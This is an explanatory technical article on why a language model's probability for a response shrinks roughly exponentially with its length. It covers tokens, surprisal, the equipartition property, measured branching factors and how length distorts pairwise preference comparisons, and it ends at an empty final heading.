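# Why the probability of a language model's response falls exponentially with length, and how this distorts pairwise comparisons

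## How a language model assigns a probability to a whole response

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models. To produce a whole response, the software draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of all its pieces.

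This product shrinks roughly exponentially as a response gets longer. Two responses to the same question can differ in probability by a factor of a billion or more, mostly because one is longer. This matters because engineers often compare texts by their probability. They have done so to pick the best of several translations, to grade models on multiple-choice questions, and to train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

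### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title of 12 words that takes 27 tokens. In their example of next-token probabilities, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The probability that the text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

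The general form of this multiplication is the chain rule of probability. Write x for the prompt (the text that the user supplies), y for the response, y_t for the token at position t, and y_<t for all the response tokens before it. Then

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the symbol ∏ means "multiply over all positions t". The chain rule is an identity. It holds for every probability distribution over sequences, so the product does not come from some design decision that a cleverer engineer could have avoided. Approximation enters only when a model ignores part of the history. The older bigram models, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, use for teaching, look at nothing but the previous word. Present-day models take in the prompt and everything generated so far.

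Suppose someone asks whether the library is open, and the response is "Yes indeed". The model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.5. It then assigns "indeed" a probability of 0.2 given "Yes", and assigns 0.9 to a special token that marks the end of the response given both words. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

### What the end token does

The end token is part of the model's vocabulary, like the ordinary tokens, and its probability is one of the factors in the product. Without that factor, the probabilities of short and long responses would not belong to the same distribution.

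A model with a vocabulary of two letters, a and b, shows why. If each letter has probability 0.5 at every position and there is no end token, the probabilities of the two one-letter texts add up to 1. So do those of the four two-letter texts, at 0.25 each, and those of the eight three-letter texts. Jurafsky and Martin point out in a footnote that a model like this defines a separate distribution for every length. If the model instead has an end token with probability 0.2 at every position, and a and b have probability 0.4 each, the responses with exactly n letters have a total probability of 0.8ⁿ × 0.2. These totals add up to 1 over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the model defines a single distribution over responses of all lengths.

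The product is the probability of a complete response only if it includes the end token's probability. In the library example, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 is the probability that the response begins with "Yes indeed", whatever follows. Multiplying by the end token's probability gives the probability that "Yes indeed" is the whole response. When software cuts a response off at a maximum length, no end token appears, so the product of the recorded probabilities is the probability that a response begins with those tokens.

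A model's next-token probabilities can add up to 1 at every step while the probabilities of all finite responses add up to less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two letters, in which every text starts with a. After each a, the model produces another a with probability 0.7, ends the text with probability 0.1, and moves to b with probability 0.2. After b, it can only produce more b's, so the text never ends. The finite texts have a total probability of 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3, and the infinite texts have the other 2/3. The total can fall short of 1 even if the end token has a positive probability at every step. In another of the paper's examples, that probability falls so fast with position that the finite texts total only about 0.70.

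Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, do not have this problem. Du and colleagues prove that the internal vectors of a Transformer of fixed depth stay inside a bounded region however long the text grows. The probability of the end token therefore never drops below some positive floor, so generation stops with probability 1. The floor may be extremely low, so a response may still be very long.

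### Logarithms, nats and perplexity

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, including the end token, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.6. Each token is then the most probable one at its position, because 0.6 is more than half. The probability of the whole response is still only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

Multiplying this many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent. At 0.6 per token, a standard 32-bit number rounds the product down to zero after a little over 200 tokens, and a 64-bit number does so before 1,500. This is called underflow, and it is the practical reason Jurafsky and Martin give for doing all the arithmetic with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the computer can add instead of multiplying. For 100 tokens at 0.6 each, the natural logarithms add up to about −51. A larger probability always has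 a larger logarithm, so this doesn't change how responses rank.

Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If two log-probabilities differ by 1 nat, the probabilities differ by a factor of e, about 2.72. A factor of ten corresponds to about 2.3 nats. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 0.9 has 0.11 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.2 has 1.61.

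The response log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

No term in this sum can be positive, so adding a token never raises a text's log-probability, and leaves it unchanged only if the token was certain. One unlikely token can lower the sum more than all the others combined. In a bigram model that Jurafsky and Martin build from queries to a restaurant database, the sentence "I want English food" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability of the end symbol. The log-probability is −10.4 nats, of which "English" contributes −6.8, because people who typed "want" into this system hardly ever typed "English" next.

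Dividing the response log-probability by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, which many papers call the length-normalised log-probability. For text that the model itself generates, the long-run average surprisal per token is the entropy rate. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability. One can read it as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty per step. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words. If the words are equally probable at every step, any text has a perplexity of 3. If their probabilities are instead 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a five-word text with four of the common word and one of a rare word has a perplexity of 1.89.

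Jurafsky and Martin explain that researchers measure a model's quality by perplexity, which adjusts for length, because the raw probability of a test text depends on how many tokens it has. In their example, a trigram model, which looks at the previous two words, reaches a perplexity of 109 on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. That perplexity corresponds to a raw probability of roughly 1 divided by a number with three million digits.

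The two example responses come out as follows.

| | "Yes indeed" (3 tokens) | 100 tokens at 0.6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Response log-probability, in nats | −2.41 | −51.08 |
| Average log-probability, in nats per token | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.67 |

The short response has a far higher response log-probability, but the long one has a higher average log-probability because its tokens were easier to predict. Neither number measures response quality. The average also depends on how the text splits into tokens, which is why Jurafsky and Martin allow perplexity comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies.

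### Sampling two responses to one prompt

To sample a response, the software lays the possible next tokens along a line from 0 to 1, each covering an interval as wide as its probability. It draws a random number, takes the token whose interval contains that number, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end token. This procedure produces any particular response y with probability exactly p(y | x), as long as nobody adjusts the next-token probabilities before the draw. (Many systems do adjust them, most often with a setting called temperature; a temperature of 1 leaves them alone.)

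Two responses are independent samples when the model generates each from the prompt alone, with fresh random numbers. The chance that both are "Yes indeed" is 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.0081. Much more often, the responses diverge at an early token. After that, the model generates each one based on its own earlier tokens, and the two can end at different lengths. Such pairs are commonly used in training. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes the usual method, which is to sample two answers from one model and ask a person which is better.

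### The response ratio and the policy ratio

People in this field loosely use both "probability ratio" and "likelihood ratio" for either of two different fractions, and many errors come from confusing the two fractions.

The response ratio compares two responses under one model: p(A | x) divided by p(B | x). The policy ratio compares two models on one response: the probability of A under a new model divided by the probability of the same A under an old one. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions, and here the rule is the language model.)

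*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives two correct answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. One has 8 words, and the other, which adds a remark on the Manhattan Project, has 24. Suppose a model gave these answers the following log-probabilities before and after further training (the numbers are invented).

| | Before training | After training | Policy ratio (after ÷ before) |
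|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −6 | −5 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 |
| Long answer | −18 | −20 | e⁻² ≈ 0.14 |
| Response ratio (short ÷ long) | e¹² ≈ 163,000 | e¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 million | e³ ≈ 20 |

The policy ratios are much closer to 1 than the response ratios. A policy ratio has the same tokens in its numerator and denominator, so most of what makes a long text improbable cancels. The response ratio has factors for 8 words in the numerator and 24 in the denominator. Keeping every policy ratio close to 1 during training therefore doesn't show how far apart the probabilities of two responses are under either model. Policy ratios also depend on length. If a new model makes each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more probable, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.

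The number in the bottom right corner, about 20, is the result of dividing one response ratio by the other, and also of dividing one policy ratio by the other. Cho's notes use both kinds of ratio. One training objective increases log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) under a single model, which is the logarithm of a response ratio. The next objective first divides each probability by the probability an older model gives the same response, as Direct Preference Optimization does. Cho does this to remove the effect of style, and his main example is wordiness, which human raters tend to reward whether or not it improves the answer.

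### From scores to preferences

Most training of a language model works token by token. Preference training works on whole responses: Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with ordinary fine-tuning on the ground that the model learns which response is better, and not merely which token comes next. A person's verdict on a pair carries no number, however, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Give every response a score s. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

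P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

The sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Score difference | Odds in favour of A | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 |

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. Doubling both scores turns a difference of 3 into 6, which raises the predicted probability that A wins from 95.3 to 99.8 per cent. The scale of the scores therefore implies how much people disagree. In a derivation given by Xu and colleagues, each person's rating of a response is a common score plus a private random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and each person picks the response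 with the higher rating. The share of people who pick A then follows the formula exactly. A difference of 10 means that the common score outweighs private taste almost completely, and that B wins about one comparison in 22,000.

The rule is a rough assumption about people's preferences. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, notes that real preferences change over time, depend on framing, and are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), so no single score per response could reproduce them. The rule remains standard because it turns pairwise judgments into a score for each response and works with scores from almost any source.

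One such source is already at hand. A language model attaches a log-probability to every response, at no extra cost and without any human rater. Xu and colleagues describe a method, inclusive learning, that uses exactly this number as the score. The exponentials in the Bradley–Terry rule then cancel the logarithms, and what remains is

P(A preferred to B) = p(A | x) / (p(A | x) + p(B | x))

The 3-token and 100-token answers above have log-probabilities of −2.41 and −51.08, a difference of 48.7 nats. If these log-probabilities are used as the scores, then under the rule a person would choose the longer answer about once in 10²¹ comparisons, regardless of their content.

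## Why the probability falls exponentially with length, from Shannon in 1948 to present models

The example in the previous section gave all 100 tokens a probability of 0.6 to keep the arithmetic easy. In real text some tokens are nearly certain and others are very unlikely, but the probability of a long sample still often falls at a roughly steady rate as the sample gets longer. This happens because the response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and the average of many random terms tends to settle near its expected value. If the average surprisal settles at h nats per token, a response of T tokens has a log-probability of about −hT and a probability of about e^(−hT).

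### Shannon's equipartition property

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved a result of this kind for random sources of text. Information theorists now call it the asymptotic equipartition property. Its simplest version concerns a source that draws every token independently from one fixed distribution. The entropy of that distribution is the expected surprisal of a token:

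h = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Let y be a sample of T tokens. For any margin ε, however small, the probability that

| −(1/T) log p(y) − h | > ε

goes to zero as T grows. This is the law of large numbers, applied to surprisals.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) gives a toy model with two tokens. At each step, the model repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. A repeat has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and a switch has 2.303, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325 nats per token. A sample of 1,000 tokens has about 100 switches, so its log-probability is about −325 and its probability is about 10⁻¹⁴¹.

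The approximation p ≈ e^(−hT) is accurate only for the exponent. In the toy model, the number of switches in 1,000 tokens typically differs from 100 by nine or ten. That changes the average surprisal per token by just 0.02 nats, but the probability of the whole text by a factor of about a billion.

Later versions of the theorem let each token depend on earlier ones, provided the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. It is ergodic if averages along one long sample match averages across many samples. Stationarity keeps the rate from drifting as the text goes on, and ergodicity gives every long sample the same rate, so a single constant h describes the source.

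Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) point out in *LLM Probability Concentration* that language models are neither stationary nor ergodic. Their measurements, described below, show that the rate usually falls as a response proceeds, which is incompatible with stationarity. Ergodicity fails because a few early tokens can determine what kind of text the rest of the response will be. Suppose a model answers some prompt with a poem half the time, at 1 nat per token, and with a table half the time, at 0.2 nats per token. The average over many responses is 0.6 nats per token, but any one long response averages close to either 1 or 0.2.

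### A version that holds for language models

Mudireddy and colleagues prove a weaker property that needs neither condition. Before a model draws the token at position t, it computes a distribution over next tokens, which has entropy H_t. The token it draws has surprisal s_t. The difference s_t − H_t is positive when the token is more surprising than expected and negative when it is less so. The expected value of this difference is zero, whatever text came before.

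The theorem is that the average of these differences goes to zero in probability as the text gets longer:

(1/T) Σ s_t − (1/T) Σ H_t → 0

So the average surprisal of a long sample is close to the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled from while writing that sample. Both averages are near 1 for the poem and near 0.2 for the table. Neither average has to settle at a fixed limit.

This more general theorem shows only that the log-probability is close to −Σ H_t, with an error that is small compared with T. The probability falls exponentially with length only if this sum grows in proportion to length. That requires the average entropy to stay roughly constant, and whether it does has to be measured.

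The proof requires surprisals to have an upper bound, so every token the model can produce must have a probability above some floor. Mudireddy and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰ as an example, which corresponds to a surprisal of 23 nats. Yang and colleagues justify the same condition by noting that computers store probabilities with limited precision.

The variance of the sum of the differences is the sum of their individual variances plus a term for how each pair of positions varies together. When the model reaches position j, the difference at any earlier position i is already fixed and the expected difference at j is still zero, so the pair's term is zero however strongly the tokens depend on each other. This leaves only the individual variances, so if no surprisal exceeds G, the variance of the sum is at most G²T and the variance of the average is at most G²/T.

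Chebyshev's inequality completes the proof. It states that a random quantity lands more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Here it gives

P( | average surprisal − average entropy | > ε ) ≤ G² / (Tε²)

This bound is too loose to guarantee much about a response of a few hundred tokens. With G at 23 nats and a margin of 0.1 nats per token, T has to reach about a million tokens before the right-hand side falls below 5 per cent.

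Mudireddy and colleagues also propose a tighter bound, using a quantity λ computed from the variances of the surprisal at each position along the sampled text. They claim that the two averages differ by more than kλ with probability at most 1/k², so by more than 2λ at most a quarter of the time. To derive this, they replace the language model with an auxiliary one that draws each token independently from the same sequence of distributions. They present the argument as informal, and it is shaky because λ depends on the sampled text. The loose bound doesn't rely on this argument.

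Taking T to infinity is also odd, because a Transformer stops with probability 1, as Du and colleagues proved. Yang and colleagues address this by padding a finished response with end tokens of probability 1. These tokens have zero surprisal and zero entropy, so for any response that ends, both averages go to zero as the padding grows, and the limit holds trivially. How close the two averages are at ordinary lengths is more useful evidence.

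Mudireddy and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At each step they kept the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, drew a token and saved the distribution. They generated 512 tokens at a time with GPT-2, and 1,024 or 10,240 with Llama. In the runs they plot, the average surprisal stays within 2λ of the average entropy. They selected these runs from a few hundred, but included a series with consecutive random seeds to guard against cherry-picking. The averages agreed even for the very long texts that were repetitive or ungrammatical. Yang and colleagues found similar agreement for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets, where the spread of the average surprisal became small enough for practical use within roughly 20 tokens.

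Average surprisal and average entropy can differ when the model did not generate the text. Mudireddy and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT, and for both the average surprisal was several λ above the average entropy. For excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, it was several λ below. The average entropy for the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, which they take as a sign that the model had memorised it. Even so, they estimate that a sample would depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens, since a probability of 0.99 per token gives only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 over 100 tokens.

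This matters for comparing responses that people or other models wrote. Such a response can be much less probable than expected from its length and the model's entropy, or much more probable if the model has memorised it.

### The typical set, and why models write long responses at all

The typical set contains the texts whose average surprisal is close to the entropy rate. (In Mudireddy and colleagues' version, the average surprisal must be close to the average entropy along the text itself.) Nearly all long samples fall into this set. For a source with a constant entropy rate h, the set contains roughly e^(hT) texts of length T, each with probability roughly e^(−hT).

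The most probable text of a given length is usually not in the typical set. In the two-token toy model, the most probable text of 1,000 tokens is the same token repeated. Its log-probability is −105, so the model produces it about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ samples. It is about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as any single text with exactly 100 switches, but there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ of those, and together they account for about 4 per cent of all samples. Most of the other samples have slightly more or slightly fewer switches.

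The typical set is large, but Mudireddy and colleagues argue that it is an exponentially shrinking fraction of all grammatical texts as length grows. They assume that the model's entropy per token stays below its maximum by some fixed gap. With a gap of 1 nat, the fraction at 200 tokens is at most about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷.

Models often produce long responses, even though each one is very improbable, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's responses to some prompt have 20 tokens and 99 per cent have 200, and that the entropy rate within each group is 0.5 nats per token.

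| | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples | 1% | 99% |
| Number of typical responses | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| Probability of each response | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Each short response is about 10³⁷ times as probable as each long one, but there are so many more long responses that a sample is 99 times as likely to be long as short. The response log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce one exact wording, and the probability of producing a long response is divided among an enormous number of possible wordings. Ranking all these responses by probability would therefore put every typical short one ahead of every typical long one, even though the model rarely writes a short one.

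### Measured rates

How fast the probability falls depends on the model and its training. Yang and colleagues measured the rate with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. One can read it, like perplexity, as a number of equally likely next tokens.

Their main experiments used Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. The tasks were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, news articles, stories, text that had to avoid a list of banned words, and continuations of random strings. For each prompt they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, discards the others and rescales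 the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Alignment training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5. The reduction was largest at the start of the response, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. A model that had many ways to begin a response then opened most of its responses in nearly the same way.

The gap between base and aligned models depends on the settings. In a separate test on MMLU science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. A lower temperature concentrates probability on fewer tokens in both models, so alignment training reduces the branching factor less.

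It is less clear which stage of training lowers the branching factor most. Yang and colleagues measured each stage on story writing using OLMo-2, a family of open models released with checkpoints from the intermediate stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent, and Direct Preference Optimization cut it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Direct Preference Optimization made the larger cut, 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. In another set of publicly released checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and Direct Preference Optimization then lowered it to 2.17.

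Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment training mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even a base model becomes predictable. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, with a small aligned model supplying a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. This fits their hypothesis, though it doesn't show that alignment training works the same way internally.

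The table gives the probability of a typical response of 300 tokens for two constant branching factors.

| Branching factor | Surprisal per token | Log-probability of 300 tokens | Probability | 100 more tokens divide it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 nats | −54.7 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 83 million |
| 3 | 1.10 nats | −329.6 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Alignment training that lowers the branching factor from 3 to 1.2 therefore makes a typical 300-token response about 10¹¹⁹ times as probable. The training greatly weakens the effect of length but does not remove it, since at 1.2 an extra hundred tokens still divide the probability by 83 million.

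The measured values are probably too low. Yang and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, because a limited number of samples misses rare, unpredictable continuations. Their estimate kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. Top-p sampling also lowers the values. The tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least 0.9, so rescaling their probabilities can reduce the surprisal by up to 0.105 nats per token. Over 300 tokens, the reduction can reach 32 nats, more than half of the 54.7 nats in the first row of the table.

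The branching factor, like perplexity, depends on the vocabulary, so Yang and colleagues compare raw values only within a model family. A base model and its aligned version share a vocabulary, which makes the ratio of their branching factors more trustworthy than either value alone.

### The rate falls as the response goes on

A constant branching factor is a simplification. Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor for every five tokens of output and found that in most cases it fell smoothly as the response continued. The decline appeared in both base and aligned models, and even when the prompt was a random string.

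Part of such a decline could arise because responses end at different positions, and those that reach position 300 may be of a more predictable kind than those that stop at 50. A further experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that this is not the full explanation. They replaced the beginning of the model's text with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement, then generally fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. They conclude that a model tends to become more predictable as it conditions on its own output, and that alignment training lowers the branching factor and steepens its early fall.

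The decline has exceptions. In a planning task, an unexpected event that spoiled part of the plan raised the branching factor for the next step, though less so in heavily aligned models. Adding information to the prompt had mixed effects, since a longer excerpt of a news article lowered the branching factor but a longer list of banned words raised it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same study, also plots entropy falling with position for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU. This plot comes from the same researcher, so it is not independent confirmation.

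If the surprisal per token falls as a response goes on, the response's probability falls more slowly than an exponential curve fitted to the first tokens. For example, the average surprisal might be 0.6 nats per token over the first hundred tokens, 0.4 over the second hundred and 0.2 over the third.

| Length | Log-probability at a constant 0.6 nats | Log-probability with the falling rate | Average surprisal with the falling rate |
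|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −60 | −60 | 0.6 |
| 200 tokens | −120 | −100 | 0.5 |
| 300 tokens | −180 | −120 | 0.4 |

At 300 tokens, the response is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as probable as the constant rate would imply. The longer response is still much less probable than the shorter one, but its average surprisal per token is lower, so comparing averages tends to favour long responses.

At greater lengths, if the surprisal levels off at 0.2 nats per token, the probability goes back to falling exponentially, at that slower rate. If the surprisal keeps shrinking towards zero, the probability can fall much more slowly. For example, if the surprisal at position t is c/t for some constant c, the total over T tokens grows only like c log T, and the probability falls roughly like 1/T^c. Doubling the length then divides the probability by about 2^c, no matter how long the text already is.

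Researchers had already observed slower-than-exponential decay in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested several sizes of GPT-3 on number sequences that followed simple arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability of these sequences fell more slowly than exponentially with length, especially under the larger versions of the model.

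These sequences were generated by formulas, not by GPT-3, so the equipartition property doesn't apply to them. They are also unusually easy to predict, because after enough digits only one simple formula fits, and a good predictor can then give each further digit a probability close to 1. In an essay or a story, the model still has some choice of words near the end.

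## How far apart the probabilities of two sampled responses lie

Suppose a model answers the same prompt twice, and each answer has a few hundred tokens. Both answers have tiny probabilities, but a pairwise comparison depends only on the ratio between them. The logarithm of this response ratio is

D = log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)

where A and B are the two independent samples. A and B come from the same distribution, so D is positive as often as it is negative and averages zero. Its variance determines how far from zero it usually lies.

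### The variance of D

Suppose every token's surprisal has mean h and standard deviation σ, and the surprisals of different tokens are independent. The log-probability of a single response of exactly T tokens then has mean −hT and variance σ²T, because the variances of independent quantities add.

The length T also varies from sample to sample. The law of total variance states that the variance of any quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. Grouping the responses by length gives

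Var(log p) = σ²E[T] + h²Var(T)

where E[T] is the mean length. The two responses are independent, so the variance of their difference is twice this:

Var(D) = 2(σ²E[T] + h²Var(T))

The σ² term arises because two responses of equal length can still differ in how many unlikely tokens they contain. The h² term arises because the longer response's probability is a product of more factors. If the standard deviation of length grows in proportion to mean length, the h² term grows with the square of mean length while the σ² term grows only linearly, so length differences matter most among long responses.

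The derivation assumes that h and σ are the same at every position and in every response, and it ignores dependence between tokens. It also assumes that length carries no information about surprisal per token, so short responses are no more predictable per token than long ones. Turning the variance into a typical ratio requires a further assumption about the shape of D's distribution, which the calculations below take to be normal.

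### A worked example

Let h be 0.5 nats and σ be 1 nat, and let responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. These values and the results calculated from them are illustrative.

| | Lengths vary | Both responses have 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from token surprisals, 2σ²E[T] | 600 | 600 |
| Variance from length, 2h²Var(T) | 5,000 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of D | 74.8 nats | 24.5 nats |
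| Median size of D | 50.5 nats | 16.5 nats |
| Median ratio, more probable to less probable | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁷ |

When lengths vary, one response is typically about 10²² times as probable as the other, and the shorter one is more probable in about nine pairs out of ten. Length differences account for most of the variance, but the typical ratio would still be about ten million between responses of exactly equal length.

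### Checking σ against varentropy

Information theorists call the variance of surprisal the varentropy, so σ is the square root of the varentropy. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) explains that the varentropy is zero only if the outcome is certain or all possible outcomes are equally likely. Mudireddy and colleagues call the standard deviation of surprisal the log-deviation, and compute it in bits from each next-token distribution.

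Entropy alone doesn't determine σ, as these four next-token distributions show.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | σ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9, with six tokens sharing the other 0.1 equally | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.9, with a hundred tokens sharing the other 0.1 equally | 0.79 | 2.04 |

The middle two have the same entropy as the worked example, but one has a σ below 1 and the other a σ above 1. For two responses of 300 tokens, a σ of 0.55 gives a median ratio of about 10,000, and a σ of 1.20 gives about 400 million. When lengths vary as in the example, σ has little effect, and the median ratio stays between about 10²¹ and 3 × 10²².

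Real text mixes tokens that are easy to predict with tokens that are hard to predict. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that as a model is given more of a text, a growing share of next tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. Suppose 80 per cent of tokens are certain and the other 20 per cent, scattered at random, have a surprisal of 2.5 nats each. The mean surprisal per token is then 0.5 nats, and the standard deviation is 1 nat.

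That makes a σ of 1 plausible, but published numbers for sampled responses are hard to find. Mudireddy and colleagues show the log-deviation only in plots. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives variances for six models, such as 2.32 and 1.45 for Llama-3.1-8B under two ways of measuring, but these are variances of the average log-probability across given sentences. They can't be used as estimates of σ, because averaging within a sentence removes much of the token-level variation, and comparing different sentences adds variation that two answers to one prompt wouldn't have.

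### Checking the entropy rate and the lengths

An entropy rate of 0.5 nats corresponds to a branching factor of 1.65. Yang and colleagues measured lower values on science and mathematics questions (1.23 to 1.35) and higher values on story writing (2.17 to 4.05 for one family of checkpoints). Their measurements are probably too low.

Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, measured how much response length varies. They generated ten responses to each prompt with the same settings, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven datasets. For each prompt, they divided the standard deviation of length by the mean, then averaged these ratios for each combination of model and dataset. The averages ranged from 7 to 45 per cent, with high values especially on some of the programming datasets. The worked example uses 33 per cent. With a mean of 300 tokens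 and the other assumptions unchanged, 7 per cent gives a median probability ratio of about 2.5 × 10⁸, and 45 per cent gives about 7 × 10²⁸.

Response lengths aren't normally distributed either. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues flagged 956 cases of degenerate text, such as endless repetition, and had to cap responses at 15,000 tokens. A few extremely long responses can greatly increase the variance of D while barely changing its median, so the variance formula is a poor guide to the typical pair when they occur.

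### What dependence between tokens changes

Tokens in a text depend strongly on one another. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) had four open models predict passages in long documents from increasing amounts of preceding text. Adding more distant text improved the predictions at every length they measured, although each doubling of the context helped less than the one before.

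For two responses of the same length T, it helps to split the log-probability into two sums:

log p(y | x) = −Σ H_t − Σ (s_t − H_t)

As before, H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t, and s_t is the surprisal of the token drawn. The covariances between terms of the sum on the right are zero, as in the proof of the equipartition property, so the variance of that sum is the total expected varentropy. Dependence between tokens has its effect through the sum of entropies, because early tokens can make the rest of the response more or less predictable.

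Even a small effect of this kind matters in a long response. Suppose the average entropy varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token, a tenth of h. Over 300 tokens, this gives a standard deviation of 15 nats, which adds 225 to each response's variance of 300. The standard deviation of D rises from 24.5 to 32.4 nats, and the median ratio rises from about 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁹. The extra variance grows with the square of the length, so it exceeds the token-level variance in longer responses.

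Dependence can also narrow the gap. An unlikely word sometimes makes the following tokens more predictable than usual, and their lower surprisal offsets the word's high surprisal. For simple Markov sources, in which the next token depends only on a limited stretch of recent text, *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012) shows that the variance per token still approaches a limit, called the varentropy rate. The formula then keeps its form, with that rate in place of σ². The measurements by Lufkin and colleagues suggest that language isn't such a source. However, they measured average surprisal, not its variance, so their results don't show how much dependence widens or narrows D.

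The rate h can also drift within a response. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of responses have higher log-probabilities than those at the beginning, in line with the falling branching factor that Yang and colleagues found. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), however, describes earlier work in which entropy per step rose as generation went on. D depends on the surprisal of the extra tokens in the longer response.

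### Length and probability in actual samples

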